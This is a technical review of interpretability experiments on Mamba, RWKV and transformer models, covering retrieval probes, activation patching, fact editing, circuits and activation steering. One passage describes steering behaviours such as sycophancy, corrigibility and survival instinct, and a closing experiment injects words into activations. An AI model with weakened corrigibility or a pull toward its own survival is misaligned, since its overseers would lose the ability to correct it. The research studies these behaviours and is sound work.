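*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a wrong answer in Mamba, using the simpler task of looking up a number in a phonebook. It tests two Mamba-2 models, an 8-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA with 56 layers and Mistral's 7.3-billion-parameter Codestral with 64. Both are much larger than the models in the other experiments.

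In tests by Yarden and colleagues, Mamba often failed to retrieve a phone number even when the prompt named the person *before* the phonebook, and it failed more often as the phonebook grew. Researchers usually blame Mamba's poor retrieval on a state too small for a long text, but naming the person first removes most of that pressure because the model needs to keep only one ten-digit number. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy on long phonebooks, from below 50%.

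To test what the state holds, one experiment replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained a linear probe for each layer to predict the target's profession. The probe's input was the full state of just over a million numbers, captured after the target entry and after later ones. Without the flag, the profession was harder to decode and became decodable only at considerably later layers.

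Yarden and colleagues take this to mean that the model stores the target poorly, rather than storing it well and failing to read it out. The probe alone doesn't quite establish that. In a phonebook of 150 entries, each profession occurs seven or eight times on average, and a linear probe can pick out the target's profession only if the state marks it in some way. A low score could mean that the state links the right profession to the right name but doesn't mark it as the target's.

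A second set of probes used the residual vector at the last digit of each phone number to predict relevance, that is, whether the entry was the one requested in the prompt. This was possible after one or two layers with the flag, but without it the probes' performance levelled off only after nearly 10 layers.

So the model identifies the right entry fairly early, but its layers seem unable to use this information yet. How strongly a layer writes a token into its state depends on the step size Δ, which the layer computes from the token's vector. When Yarden and colleagues trained probes on the Δ values instead, relevance began to appear at about the layer where it became readable in the vector, but took roughly another 10 layers to build up. By then, some of the layers that should have stored the number had already failed to store it.

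Interventions on Δ support this account. Copying the Δ values for the target's ten digits from a run with the flag into a run without it raised accuracy almost to the flagged level. The reverse swap lowered it to the unflagged level. Multiplying the ten digits' Δ values by a large enough factor made retrieval nearly perfect. When the values were copied into progressively more layers, starting from the bottom, most of the gain came in the early and middle layers. In the earlier part of that range, relevance was already perfectly decodable from the vector, but Δ did not adequately reflect it.

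This result shows the difference between readable and used information more clearly than any of the lens results do, because it identifies the component that fails to use the information. But like the lens results, it doesn't distinguish successes from failures, since Yarden and colleagues trained and scored their probes on all prompts together. If late relevance causes the failures, Δ should separate the target from the other entries at an earlier layer in the prompts the model gets right than in those it gets wrong. They could check this with the activations they already collect.

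## Swapping and removing activations

Yarden and colleagues changed Δ and measured the effect on accuracy, which showed that Δ controls retrieval. Other researchers have similarly replaced or removed residual vectors and recurrent states, and what an experiment tests depends on which of these it changes.

### What a patch changes

In activation patching, the replacement usually comes from a prompt that differs from the original in one respect, such as the person it names.

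Suppose we replace the residual vector after layer 20 at token 5. Layers 21 and above read the new vector, write it into their states and carry it forward to later tokens. Layers 1 to 20 have already updated their states for token 5, so they keep the old content and still supply it at later tokens. The upper layers' states still contain what they stored from tokens 1 to 4.

Replacing layer 20's state at token 5, by contrast, changes that layer's output at token 5 and at every later token until the new content fades. It affects higher layers only through what layer 20 adds to the residual stream.

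A two-layer model whose residual vectors and states are single numbers shows how far the results can differ. Each layer multiplies its old state by 0.9, adds its input, and adds the new state to the residual stream. The first token is 1 in the clean prompt and 0 in the corrupted one, and the next two tokens are 0 in both. At token 3, the clean run outputs 4.05 and the corrupted run outputs 0.

| Copied from the clean run into the corrupted run | Output at token 3 | Share restored |
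|---|---|---|
| Residual after layer 1, at token 1 | 1.62 | 40% |
| Layer 1's state, at token 1 | 3.24 | 80% |
| Both of these | 4.05 | 100% |
| Residual after layer 1, at token 3 | 1.62 | 40% |
| Layer 2's state, at token 3 | 3.24 | 80% |

The first patch leaves layer 1's state at 0, so the layer contributes nothing at tokens 2 and 3. The fourth patch gives layer 2 the right input at token 3, but layer 2's state still lacks what it should have stored earlier. A residual patch can therefore have a weak effect because the rest of the information travels through the states.

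A transformer also keeps the vectors that its lower layers stored before a patch, but a researcher can replace those vectors for one token alone. A recurrent state mixes all earlier tokens, so a state patch is specific only if the two prompts are nearly identical.

### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Sen Sharma and colleagues patched the residual stream of the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, which has 64 layers. A clean prompt might be "Michael Jordan professionally played", which the model completes with "basketball". The corrupted prompt names Pelé instead, so the answer becomes "soccer". They copied one clean vector at a time into the corrupted run and measured the indirect effect:

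indirect effect = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Each p is the probability of "basketball" in that run. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the probability, and 1 means it fully restored the clean probability.

Across 400 facts of six kinds, such as athletes' sports and companies' headquarters, patching had strong effects on average at the last token of the subject ("Jordan") in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. The change was sharp. Up to layer 46, patching worked at the subject and had little effect at the end of the prompt. After that layer, patching at the end of the prompt restored the answer completely, while patching at the subject had a negligible effect.

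The answer "basketball" is completely restored even though the later layers' states still hold what they stored about Pelé. Those layers therefore can't be drawing much on that content to choose the answer.

The changeover comes about 72% of the way through the model, close to where Billa's lens accuracy starts to rise on other models. Billa applies the logit lens to the last token of the prompt, so it could miss a fact that the model has already retrieved at the subject. The late rise in accuracy may therefore reflect when the answer reaches the last token rather than when the model retrieves it.

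### Which part of the layer matters

In transformers, MLP outputs have strong effects at the subject but not at the end of the prompt, and attention outputs do the opposite. Sen Sharma and colleagues looked for the same division in Mamba by restoring one component at a time over windows of ten layers. The output of the recurrence behaved like attention, with strong effects only at the end of the prompt. No component behaved like an MLP, though the gate came closest, with very weak effects.

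Restoring a layer's whole output at the subject had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring the recurrence and the gate separately. Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the output matrix, which maps the product of the recurrence and the gate back to the residual stream.

The output matrix is the same in every run, so that attribution doesn't follow. A remainder arises whenever two multiplied values change together. If both values are 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, their product rises from 1 to 9. Restoring either value alone raises the product only to 3, a quarter of the full change, so the two separate effects add up to half of it. The remainder in Mamba is better evidence that the recurrence and the gate work together at the subject.

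### Why there is no exact way to block attention

In a transformer, a researcher can stop token q from reading token k by setting one attention score to minus infinity. Mamba has no such score, although its recurrence is linear, so the contribution of token k to the recurrence's output at token q has an exact formula:

contribution = C_q (A_q ··· A_(k+1)) B_k c_k

Here c_k is the input to the recurrence at token k, and subtracting the contribution should remove that token's influence. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried this, but the model could often still use information from token k in copying and factual recall.

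The information leaks through the short convolution, which runs before the recurrence and spans four tokens, so token k also affects c at the next three tokens. Subtracting token k's share from those later values is difficult because a nonlinear function, SiLU, follows the convolution. If two tokens each contribute 1, SiLU turns their sum of 2 into 1.76. Applied to each 1 separately, it gives 0.73, for a total of only 1.46, so there is no unique way to divide 1.76 between the tokens.

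Sen Sharma and colleagues settled for a less precise method. They replaced token k's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, which stops information from token k reaching any later token in that layer. They did this in windows of ten layers for 700 facts.

- Blocking the tokens outside the subject, which specify the question, lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50% in the early-middle layers.
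- Blocking the whole subject did the most damage in the early layers and again around layers 43–48.
- Blocking only the subject's last token did damage around layers 20–21, where the model seems to need the full name.

The second result fits the changeover at layer 46, and together they suggest that the recurrence carries information about the subject forward at this depth. The location is approximate because each window covers ten layers. The method also disturbs every token between the subject and the end of the prompt, so it can't show that the last token gets this information directly from the subject.

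### Rewriting a fact

Sen Sharma and colleagues also changed the model's weights with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that one of them, David Bau, had earlier developed for transformers with Kevin Meng and others. ROME treats a weight matrix W as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k* is the matrix's input at the subject's last token. Gradient descent finds a value v* that would make the model give a new answer, such as "England" for the country of which Emmanuel Macron is president. ROME then adds a matrix Δ_W so that

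(W + Δ_W) k* ≈ v*

The simplest choice is Δ_W = (v* − W k*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀ k*), which has rank one. It doesn't change the output for any input orthogonal to k*, so it should have little effect on unrelated subjects. ROME's update is also designed to limit changes to other facts.

They tested the edits on 2,000 counterfactual statements. The overall score was the harmonic mean of three rates: how often the new answer became more probable than the old one, how often this still held when the question was reworded, and how often similar subjects kept their correct answers.

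Edits to any of a layer's three large projection matrices, which feed the recurrence, the gate and the output, scored well across a range of early and middle layers. Edits to the output matrix worked best. For the gate and output matrices, scores fell after about layer 43, around the depth where the subject's information starts to move to later tokens.

That range is so broad that successful edits are a poor way to locate a fact. An edit only needs to put the right vector into the residual stream before later layers use it, wherever the original fact comes from. Sen Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work on transformers in which the locations that patching identified were not necessarily the best places to edit.

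A separate test measured how well a simple function could replace the model's computation from the subject's vector to the answer. For each relation, or kind of fact, the function was one linear map plus a constant, based on the average derivative over five examples. (The Jacobian lens also averages derivatives, but over general text.) The function gave the right answer for more than half of the facts in only 10 of 26 relations, compared with 11 of 26 in Pythia. It did poorly in both models when a relation had many possible answers. So for some relations the subject's vector already holds the answer in a form that a single map can extract, but the test provides no evidence of this for most relations.

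### Swapping capitals at the last token

Shinde gave the compressed 48-layer Mamba-2 prompts of the form "The capital of France is" and replaced the last token's residual vector, one layer at a time, with the one from the same prompt about Germany. The swap counted as a flip if "Berlin" became more probable than "Paris".

All 45 pairs of the ten capitals flipped between layers 32 and 36. The probabilities were only 0.001 to 0.01, so a flip changes which of two unlikely continuations is more probable but doesn't make the model answer "Berlin". The consistency is still hard to attribute to chance, though the pairs are not independent because each capital appears in nine of them.

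The five-layer window is less precise than it looks. Shinde reports a mean flip layer of 34 and a standard deviation of 2.0, the largest possible for values between 32 and 36 with that mean. About half the pairs must therefore have flipped at layer 32 and about half at layer 36, with almost none in between. This suggests that Shinde may have tested only every fourth layer, in which case a flip recorded at layer 32 could have become possible as early as layer 29.

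Shinde also writes that no pair flips after layer 36. This must refer to the *first* layer at which each pair flips, because the vector swapped at the final layer determines the entire output, so a swap there must flip any pair for which the model prefers the right capital without a swap. The experiment therefore finds where swaps begin to work, which need not be where the model stores or retrieves the fact.

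Shinde concludes that these layers causally encode the association between country and capital. But a swap would have the same effect if the vector contained only "Germany" and later layers derived "Berlin" from it. Sen Sharma and colleagues' results make this a serious alternative. In their model, information about the subject has its effect at the subject's own token until about 72% of the way through the layers, and layers 32 to 36 are between 69% and 77% of the way through Shinde's model.

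Even the country's identity may reach the last token earlier than the flips suggest. "France" comes just before "is", so the short convolution can pass information about it to the last token in the first layer. An early swap would replace that information, but the layers above would still have France in their states and could supply it again. In the two-layer example, replacing the residual vector at the last token likewise restored only 40% of the output.

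Swapping vectors between different questions could help separate the two explanations. An experimenter could put the vector from the end of "The currency of Japan is" into "The capital of France is". If "Tokyo" becomes more probable than "Paris", the vector must have carried the country, because Tokyo is not the answer to either original question. If "yen" becomes more probable instead, the vector may have carried a finished answer, or both the country and the question.

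Shinde also reports that ten principal components capture 95% of the variance across the ten capitals' vectors at layer 33, and takes this as evidence that facts occupy a space of 10 to 16 dimensions. But if there were one vector per capital, nine components would capture all of the variance, so the analysis must have used more vectors or contain an error. Ten capitals are also too few to measure how many dimensions factual knowledge occupies.

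### A circuit for names

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, patched the recurrent state as well as the residual stream. They looked for a circuit, a small set of components that can perform a task on its own, in a 370-million-parameter Mamba with 48 layers. One of their prompts introduces three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The answer is "Lucas", the name that appears only once. The model gets about 96% of such prompts right.

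In most experiments, they replaced activations in the clean run with activations from a corrupted prompt that had one name changed. This tests whether the model needs the original activation, whereas Sen Sharma and colleagues' restorations test whether an activation is enough to bring the answer back. The main measure was the difference between the two candidate names' scores, scaled so that the clean run scores 1 and the corrupted run scores 0.

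Replacing a layer's input had the largest effects at layers 0 and 39, counting from 0, and setting a layer's output to zero did the most damage at the same two layers. To find which layers move information between tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first gave every layer's convolution, and hence its recurrence, input from the corrupted run. They then restored layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first choice, and layer 15 was also in every resulting set. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, so it seems mostly to process each token separately.

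Within layer 39, the convolution moves each name forward by one token before the recurrence stores it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso established this by patching the convolution's input from each relative position. At the position just after the name, the input that mattered came from the previous token, which is the name itself. Patching the recurrence's input at the name's own position would therefore miss the name's information.

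They then replaced the state of layer 39 with the state from the corrupted run. This changed the answer when done at any token from the one after the altered name to the last token of the prompt, but replacing the layer's output changed the answer only at the last token. Layer 39 therefore holds the names in its state while the model reads the rest of the prompt, then adds the information needed for the answer to the residual stream at the end. This is direct evidence that a pure recurrent model uses the information in its state, though it comes from one small model and one type of sentence.

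Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also substituted one name for another. For each name and position, they averaged the input to layer 39's recurrence over 50 to 100 prompts. When they subtracted the old name's average and added the new one's, the model scored the new name higher than the old one more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but those from the fourth and fifth, where names are repeated, were much less compatible with them.

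In this model the convolution reaches back only two tokens, because its weights for the third are always zero, probably due to a bug in the training code. It therefore cannot tell a first mention of a name from a repeated one in these sentences, so that difference must come from a layer before 39. Since the task is to find the name that isn't repeated, the earlier layers have already done an important part of it.

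An automated search for important connections between layers gave a similar result. In a circuit with 85.2% accuracy, removing all of layer 39's connections except those from the last token lowered accuracy only to 83.8%.

### Patching how much the state stores

In the phonebook experiments, copying Δ from a prompt that flags the right entry raised accuracy almost to the flagged level. Yarden and colleagues repeated the experiment with each layer's full input vector in place of Δ. Accuracy rose in nearly the same pattern as they patched more layers, mostly in the early and middle ones, even though the input vector also determines what the layer writes and how it reads the state. The wrong Δ values therefore seem to account for most of the failure in those layers.

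According to Yarden and colleagues, *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) finds that a few specialised "gather" and "aggregate" heads perform most of the retrieval, and that state-space models perform the aggregate step less sharply than transformers.

### Removing what the Jacobian lens can read

Patching a whole state shows that something in it matters, but not that the model uses the concepts a lens can read there. To test this in the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, Wang and Reid removed the readable directions. At each layer from 16 to 48 and each token, an algorithm called gradient pursuit chose up to ten word directions from the Jacobian lens that best described the activation. They then ran the model again and removed the part of the activation that lay in the span of those directions:

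x_new = x − Q Qᵀ x

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen directions. The table shows how many of 37 initially correct answers stayed correct after this removal, along with several comparisons.

| Removed | Correct answers left |
|---|---|
| State: up to ten lens directions | 37 of 37 |
| Residual: up to ten lens directions | 22 of 37 |
| Residual: coordinates 2–11 | 22 of 37 |
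| Residual: random choice from coordinates 2–21 | 26 of 37 |
| Residual: lens directions built without coordinate 2107 | 12 of 37 |
| Residual: coordinate 2107 alone | 0 of 37 |

The model does not appear to depend on the readable directions in the state, and the comparisons leave it unclear whether it depends on those in the residual stream. Wang and Reid chose coordinates 2–11 and 2–21, apparently the largest ones after 2107, to match the amount of variation that the lens directions remove. Removing these coordinates did about as much damage as removing the lens directions, so the loss of 15 answers could come from removing a large part of the vector, whatever that part represents.

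Coordinate 2107 accounts for 85% of the residual vector's squared length on average across these layers. Because each layer normalises its input, removing this coordinate makes all the others about 2.6 times larger (1/√0.15). This rescaling alone could badly disrupt the computation, even if the coordinate carried no information about the answer.

The lens directions for many different words share a component along coordinate 2107, so removing a direction meant to represent "Canada" can also remove part of that coordinate. But when Wang and Reid set the coordinate to zero in the lens before choosing the directions, the damage increased and only 12 answers survived. The shared component therefore can't fully explain the damage. The low number of surviving answers suggests that the model uses some of what the lens reads, but the 95% intervals overlap slightly (20–49% for these directions and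 44–74% for coordinates 2–11).

Mamba-3 has the same problem as Mamba-2, but not every model does. In Mamba-3, one coordinate accounts for 94% of the squared length, and removing it eliminated all 32 correct answers. In Mamba-1 and the hybrid Nemotron, the largest coordinate accounts for about 20%, and removing it left 22 of 27 correct answers in Mamba-1 and 43 of 47 in Nemotron.

The state result, 37 of 37, is a weaker negative result than it appears. Removing ten directions may change very little in a state with hundreds of thousands of numbers. The experiment also left the residual stream and the states of layers outside 16–48 intact, so a concept could have survived there. Models can tolerate much larger removals. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could remove about half of their Mamba's layers, choosing the least harmful layer each time, with minimal loss of accuracy.

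The result also does not conflict with the circuit for names, where replacing a single layer's state changed the answer, because that experiment replaced the entire state, including whatever the Jacobian lens cannot read. A direct comparison would make both changes on the same prompt. One could replace Mamba-2's states after "Needle" in the Space Needle question with those from a question about a landmark in another city, then repeat the test, swapping only the components along the two cities' lens directions. If only the full replacement changed the answer, the answer would depend on something in the state other than the city the lens can read.

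## Steering concepts in the residual stream and the recurrent state

Removing a concept from a model's activations can show that the model's output depends on it. Steering tests whether adding the concept is enough to change the output. The simplest way to get a direction to add is to subtract one average activation from another.

### Difference-of-means steering

Paulo and colleagues borrowed a method from work on transformers called contrastive activation addition. They took multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction from humans). One question tells the model that its developers want it to use more slang, then asks whether it consents. Every question has two answers, and each appears in two versions, one ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and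 one ending in the other letter. At each layer the steering vectors are

residual vector = mean(h | behaviour) − mean(h | no behaviour)

state vector = mean(s | behaviour) − mean(s | no behaviour)

The steering vector is the average activation with the behaviour minus the average without it, both taken at the answer letter. In a new run, the experimenter multiplies this vector by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and adds the result to the activations. If one coordinate averages 2.0 with the behaviour and 1.4 without it, the vector's value there is 0.6, so a multiplier of 2 adds 1.2 to that coordinate.

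Paulo and colleagues applied this to a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5, after fine-tuning both on chat data. They compared Mamba with BTLM-3b, a transformer pretrained on the same text and given the same fine-tuning. They compared RWKV-5 with Llama-2-7b-chat, which matches it only in size, so differences between those two are weak evidence about architecture.

Steering had its strongest effects in the middle layers of all four models. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 for Mamba (on survival instinct) and 0.2 for BTLM (on hallucination), while sycophancy and refusal hardly changed. RWKV responded less than Llama on some behaviours but more predictably. Llama's response sometimes reversed as the steering multiplier increased.

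All of these figures come from whichever layer worked best. With 64 layers to choose from, even a useless vector would appear to have some effect. Repeating the selection with random vectors of the same size would show how much of the 0.15 comes from picking the best layer.

Adding the state vector also changed the behaviour of both Mamba and RWKV. Adding both vectors usually worked slightly better than adding only one, but the combined effect was always smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the residual edit already alters the state, so the state edit partly repeats the same change.

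Even independent edits would raise a probability by less than the sum of their separate effects, because a probability can't exceed 1, but at these sizes the shortfall should be small. If one edit raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.65, two independent edits of equal strength would raise it to about 0.775, a gain of 0.275 instead of 0.30. A joint effect barely larger than the effect of one edit therefore suggests that the edits overlap.

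A state edit needs to be made only once. Paulo and colleagues built a state vector from the instructions "Use French." and "Write in English." and added half of it to RWKV's state just before the model began a story about dogs, and the whole story came out in French. The edit's effect on the state may not have lasted that long, since after a few words of French the model's own text would keep it in French. Paulo and colleagues chose this example and gave no success rate.

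### Predicting where steering works

Paulo and colleagues had to try every layer to find where to steer. Billa proposes choosing the layer by logit lens accuracy, arguing that steering works where the lens can already decode the answer.

Write C(h) for the logit lens's scores for a vector h. If C is roughly linear, adding a direction d to the residual vector at layer l gives

C(h_l + d) ≈ C(h_l) + C(d)

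The effect of steering then depends on C(d). If the unembedding maps d to "Spanish", adding d makes "Spanish" more likely. When lens accuracy is high, the vectors for prompts with the answer "Spanish" already point towards that token, so the difference between their average and the average for other prompts should too.

The approximation applies the unembedding at layer l, as if no layers came after it. This is reasonable near the output. But in the middle of a model, a direction that has no meaning under the unembedding can still become "Spanish" twenty layers later. The Jacobian lens is meant to capture this kind of effect.

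To test the prediction, Billa wrote 25 families of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" or "Asia", and kept the number of prompts and the sentence templates similar across families. Gemma-2-2B could be tested on 24 families and four other transformers on 23. A family's highest lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect at any layer. On Gemma, continents reached a lens accuracy of 0.411, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.198. Both numbers were zero for "ancient" and "modern".

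Families like that last one account for much of the correlation. Half of the families on Gemma have a peak lens accuracy above 0.1, and among these the correlation is only 0.52. With the same cutoff, it drops to 0.50 on Pythia-2.8B but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three models. Lens accuracy is therefore a decent way to rule out concepts that won't steer. How well it ranks the rest seems to depend on the model, though the estimates are rough because only 9 to 14 families remain in each case. Parity is a clear exception, since its lens accuracy on Gemma reaches 0.265 but steering adds only 0.006. This is because the direction separating even from odd numbers does not point towards the word "odd".

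The prediction about *layers* is harder to assess, since lens accuracy and steering effects both rise towards the output. Billa corrected for this by removing the linear trend with layer number, which left a correlation of 0.507. But both quantities stay near zero for most of the model and then climb steeply, and two curves of that shape remain correlated after a linear correction even if they are related only through depth.

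A better benchmark is the simple rule of always steering at the second-to-last layer. The table shows how much of the best possible effect each rule achieves on Gemma, with the final layer excluded from the layers considered for the lens rule.

| Family | Highest lens accuracy | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 100% | 100% |
| Word transformation | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Analogy | 100% | 100% |
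| Arithmetic | 100% | 92% |
| Geography | 100% | 79% |

Using the lens improves results only on arithmetic and geography, and the geography improvement depends on excluding the final layer. When Billa allowed that layer, the lens selected it, and steering there achieved 0.1% of the best effect. The perfect score on analogy is weak evidence either way, because its steering direction came from only three prompts with the target answer.

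Billa also steered twenty prompts about London towards "Paris". When steered at layer 22, where lens accuracy was 0.20, Gemma continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13, the middle of the model, did not change the completion.

### Why behaviours steer in the middle and facts steer late

That failure at layer 13 does not necessarily contradict the finding that middle layers steer best, because a direction must meet different requirements in the two experiments.

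Billa's target is one fixed token, so a direction that the unembedding maps to "Spanish" works on every prompt. It works best when few layers remain to change it. In the multiple-choice test, the answer that shows the behaviour may be A in one question and B in the next. If the letters are balanced, a direction that only favours A hurts on as many questions as it helps. The edit has to favour the behaviour itself, before the model matches that behaviour to a letter, so it should work best at an earlier layer.

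How factual information moves through the layers may also contribute. In the Mamba model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied, information about the subject had its effect at the subject's own token until well past the middle layers. If most models work this way, the last token's vector in a middle layer contains little about the answer, and averaging it over many prompts won't produce a useful direction.

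Billa explains the difference by separability, which is how well a classifier can tell two groups of activations apart. In a small Llama model, harmful and harmless requests are 98.8% separable at the middle layer, so steering with a refusal direction should work there. But Billa's classifiers on Gemma scored highly at every layer, including those where steering fails, and Billa concludes that such scores do not predict where steering works. So separability can't be the reason that steering refusal works at the middle layer.

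One could test the letter explanation by asking the same factual questions in both formats. If the explanation is right, the best layer for steering towards "Paris" should be closer to the middle when the model has to answer with A or B.

### The missing test on Mamba and RWKV

In April 2026, Billa steered only transformers and left steering on Mamba and RWKV to future work. Compute is not much of an obstacle, since the main experiments took about four hours on one consumer graphics card.

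A convincing version would need the following:

- **Models.** Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B have published lens accuracies to check against. Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B would add a recurrent model and a transformer trained on the same text.
- **Layers.** The experimenter should steer at every layer and first check the layer labels, since the published ones may be off by one.
- **Residual and state edits.** These should run separately and then together. Their raw sizes are not comparable, so one option is to scale them until they disturb unrelated prompts equally. Billa already measures that disturbance.
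- **Controls.** Each real direction needs random ones of the same size, as well as directions built from the same prompts with shuffled answers.
- **Depth.** Within a single layer, families with higher lens accuracy should steer better. Depth is then the same for all of them and cannot produce the correlation.

RWKV's geography prompts would be the most interesting case, because the lens at layer 21 gives the right answer far more often than the model's output does. On Billa's account, steering should work best around layer 21. But if layers 22 and 23 replace the right answers, they may also cancel the steering.

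Edits to the recurrent state do not yet test a prediction, because there is no logit lens for the state. The state version of the Jacobian lens is the natural substitute, and it has already provided steering directions.

### Three ways to replace one concept with another

Wang and Reid steer by replacing a concept instead of just adding one. Take a model that would answer "Canada" when asked to name a country, and suppose we want "Brazil". Let a be the lens direction for "Canada" and b the one for "Brazil", both of length 1, and let x be a residual vector or a flattened state. The three edits are

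coordinate exchange: x − 2d (d·x)/(d·d), where d = b − a

signed transfer: x + (a·x)(b − a)

sign-guarded steering: x + |a·x|(b − a)

Exchange swaps the amounts of "Canada" and "Brazil" in x. Signed transfer moves the "Canada" part to "Brazil". Wang and Reid introduced sign-guarded steering, which does the same as signed transfer but ignores the sign of the "Canada" part.

A vector with two coordinates, the first for "Canada" and the second for "Brazil", shows how they differ:

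| Before | Exchange | Signed transfer | Sign-guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (−3, 1) | (1, −3) | (0, −2) | (−6, 4) |

Exchange raises "Brazil" only in the first row. In the other two, the vector already contains more "Brazil" than "Canada", so exchanging them lowers "Brazil". Signed transfer fails in the third row, where the amount of "Canada" is negative. Only the guarded edit raises "Brazil" in all three rows.

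This guarantee applies only to the edited vector. The gap between the two coordinates grows by 2|a·x|(1 − a·b), which is never negative, but later layers can still alter the result.

### Naming the target

In the main test, the prompt contains a few sample questions and answers ("Name a fruit", "Grape") and ends with a request for a member of another category, such as a country. Wang and Reid edited every prompt token at every layer they could in the middle half of the model. A trial succeeded if the target, which started outside the top ten, entered the top five.

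On Mamba-2, exchange succeeded in 114 of 335 trials and guarded steering succeeded in 333. If only first places count as successes, exchange succeeded in 69 trials and guarded steering in 314. Random directions of the same size succeeded at most four times in any run.

| Model | Trials | Exchange | Signed transfer | Guarded | Guarded, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 446 | 85 | 446 | 426 | 290 |
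| Mamba-2 | 335 | 114 | 47 | 333 | 258 |
| Mamba-3 | 728 | 207 | 703 | 677 | 662 |
| Nemotron (hybrid) | 621 | 130 | 583 | 621 | 489 |
| Pythia | 399 | 242 | 399 | 298 | – |

Except in the last column, the edits change the residual stream and the state together, or the residual stream alone in Pythia.

The comparison with exchange is biased in favor of guarded steering because the two methods make edits of different sizes. In the first row of the two-coordinate example, the guarded edit moves the vector 1.5 times as far as exchange does, and repeated edits build up over tokens and layers. Wang and Reid acknowledge that they have not shown guarded steering to be better at equal strength.

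Signed transfer is a fairer comparison because it moves any given vector by exactly as much as the guarded edit and differs only when a·x is negative. Guarded steering is far better on Mamba-2, slightly better on Nemotron, and worse on Mamba-1, Mamba-3 and Pythia, so the guard does not generally improve steering in the residual stream. It matters much more in the state, where signed transfer alone succeeded in 32 trials on Mamba-1, none on Mamba-2, 115 on Mamba-3 and 7 on Nemotron. The amount of a concept in the state is probably often negative, so the signed edits partly cancel.

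Two further checks on Mamba-2's state tested the edit's direction separately from its size. Reversing the guarded edit gave no successes and lowered the target's rank in all 335 trials. When Wang and Reid instead limited the edit at each site to a fixed fraction (about 0.026%), the target's rank improved in 332 trials but reached the top five in only 49. The direction is therefore right in almost every trial, but most of the 258 successes also needed a larger edit.

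A stronger intervention can also make the result worse. In one Mamba-1 trial, "Brazil" started at rank 20. Guarded steering raised it to rank 1 when applied to the residual stream and to rank 2 when applied to the recurrent state. When both edits were applied together, it fell to rank 11,560, and the model's top token was "b".

These results also bear on Billa's prediction. The edits go no higher than about 75% of the way up the layers, and logit-lens accuracy on Mamba-1.4B is reportedly zero for the first 70–80% of layers. Yet residual edits alone made the larger Mamba-1 name the target in 417 of 446 trials with the guard and in all 446 without it. So a concept can be steerable at layers where the logit lens fails, if the steering direction accounts for what later layers do. This doesn't refute the prediction, which concerns difference-of-means directions and factual prompts, but it means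 low lens accuracy is a poor reason to rule out steering at a layer.

### Naming a concept is not using it

If an edit has really replaced one concept with another, the model should also answer questions based on the new one. Wang and Reid tested this on 90 two-hop questions. One involves an elephant's nose, and the requested answer after the edit from "elephant" to "snake" is "tongue". The table shows how often each model gave the requested answer.

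| Model | Guarded: residual | Guarded: state | Guarded: both | Signed: residual | Signed: state | Signed: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Mamba-2 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mamba-3 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 14 |

Each Mamba model gives the requested answer once with no edit at all, so a score of 1 means no effect.

Mamba-3's 16 answers from state edits are the best evidence that a recurrent model can use a concept placed in its state. Three sets of random directions each gave 1 answer, and 15 of the 16 answers were new. The highest possible count is also well below 90, because unedited Mamba-3 answers only 27 of the original questions correctly. If it knows about as many of the substituted answers, state steering worked in more than half of the cases where it could have.

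With guarded edits to both the residual stream and the recurrent state, Mamba-3 gave none of the requested answers. In 74 of the 90 trials it named the concept instead, such as "snake". Wang and Reid describe this as interference between the two edits. But the guarded residual edit also scored 0 without a state edit, and with signed transfer the joint edit did slightly better than the state edit alone. A simpler explanation is that the guarded residual edit promotes the concept word so strongly that the model outputs it wherever it has to produce a word, and a state edit can't undo that. Gradually weakening the residual edit while keeping the state edit fixed would test this.

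Steering the residual stream and the recurrent state together can also work better than steering either one alone. On a related test, where replacing France with Canada should change the capital to Ottawa, guarded edits to both in Mamba-2 produced the requested answer in 23 of 192 cases, compared with 8 for the residual stream alone and 2 for the state alone.

The success of editing the state hasn't carried over to the other pure models, though Mamba-1's score of 1 is not quite a fair test because it comes from editing only 12 of the 33 state layers in the band. Signed transfer in all 33, using directions from the readout-only lens, scored 7. The same lens raised Mamba-3's signed score from 12 to 19.

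### Can a model report an injected word?

In another experiment, Wang and Reid told the models that a researcher might inject a word into their activations, then injected one at eight times the size of a typical activation. They also supplied the start of the reply, which stated that the model had detected an injected thought and stopped just before the word. They scored only the next token, so the experiment did not test whether the model could detect the injection.

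| Model | Injected into the state | Injected into the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-2 | 4 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 | 49 of 101 | 6 of 101 |
| Nemotron | 93 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Pythia | – | 2 of 99 |

Without an injection, "lightning" ranked 18,967th on Mamba-3. With one, it ranked first.

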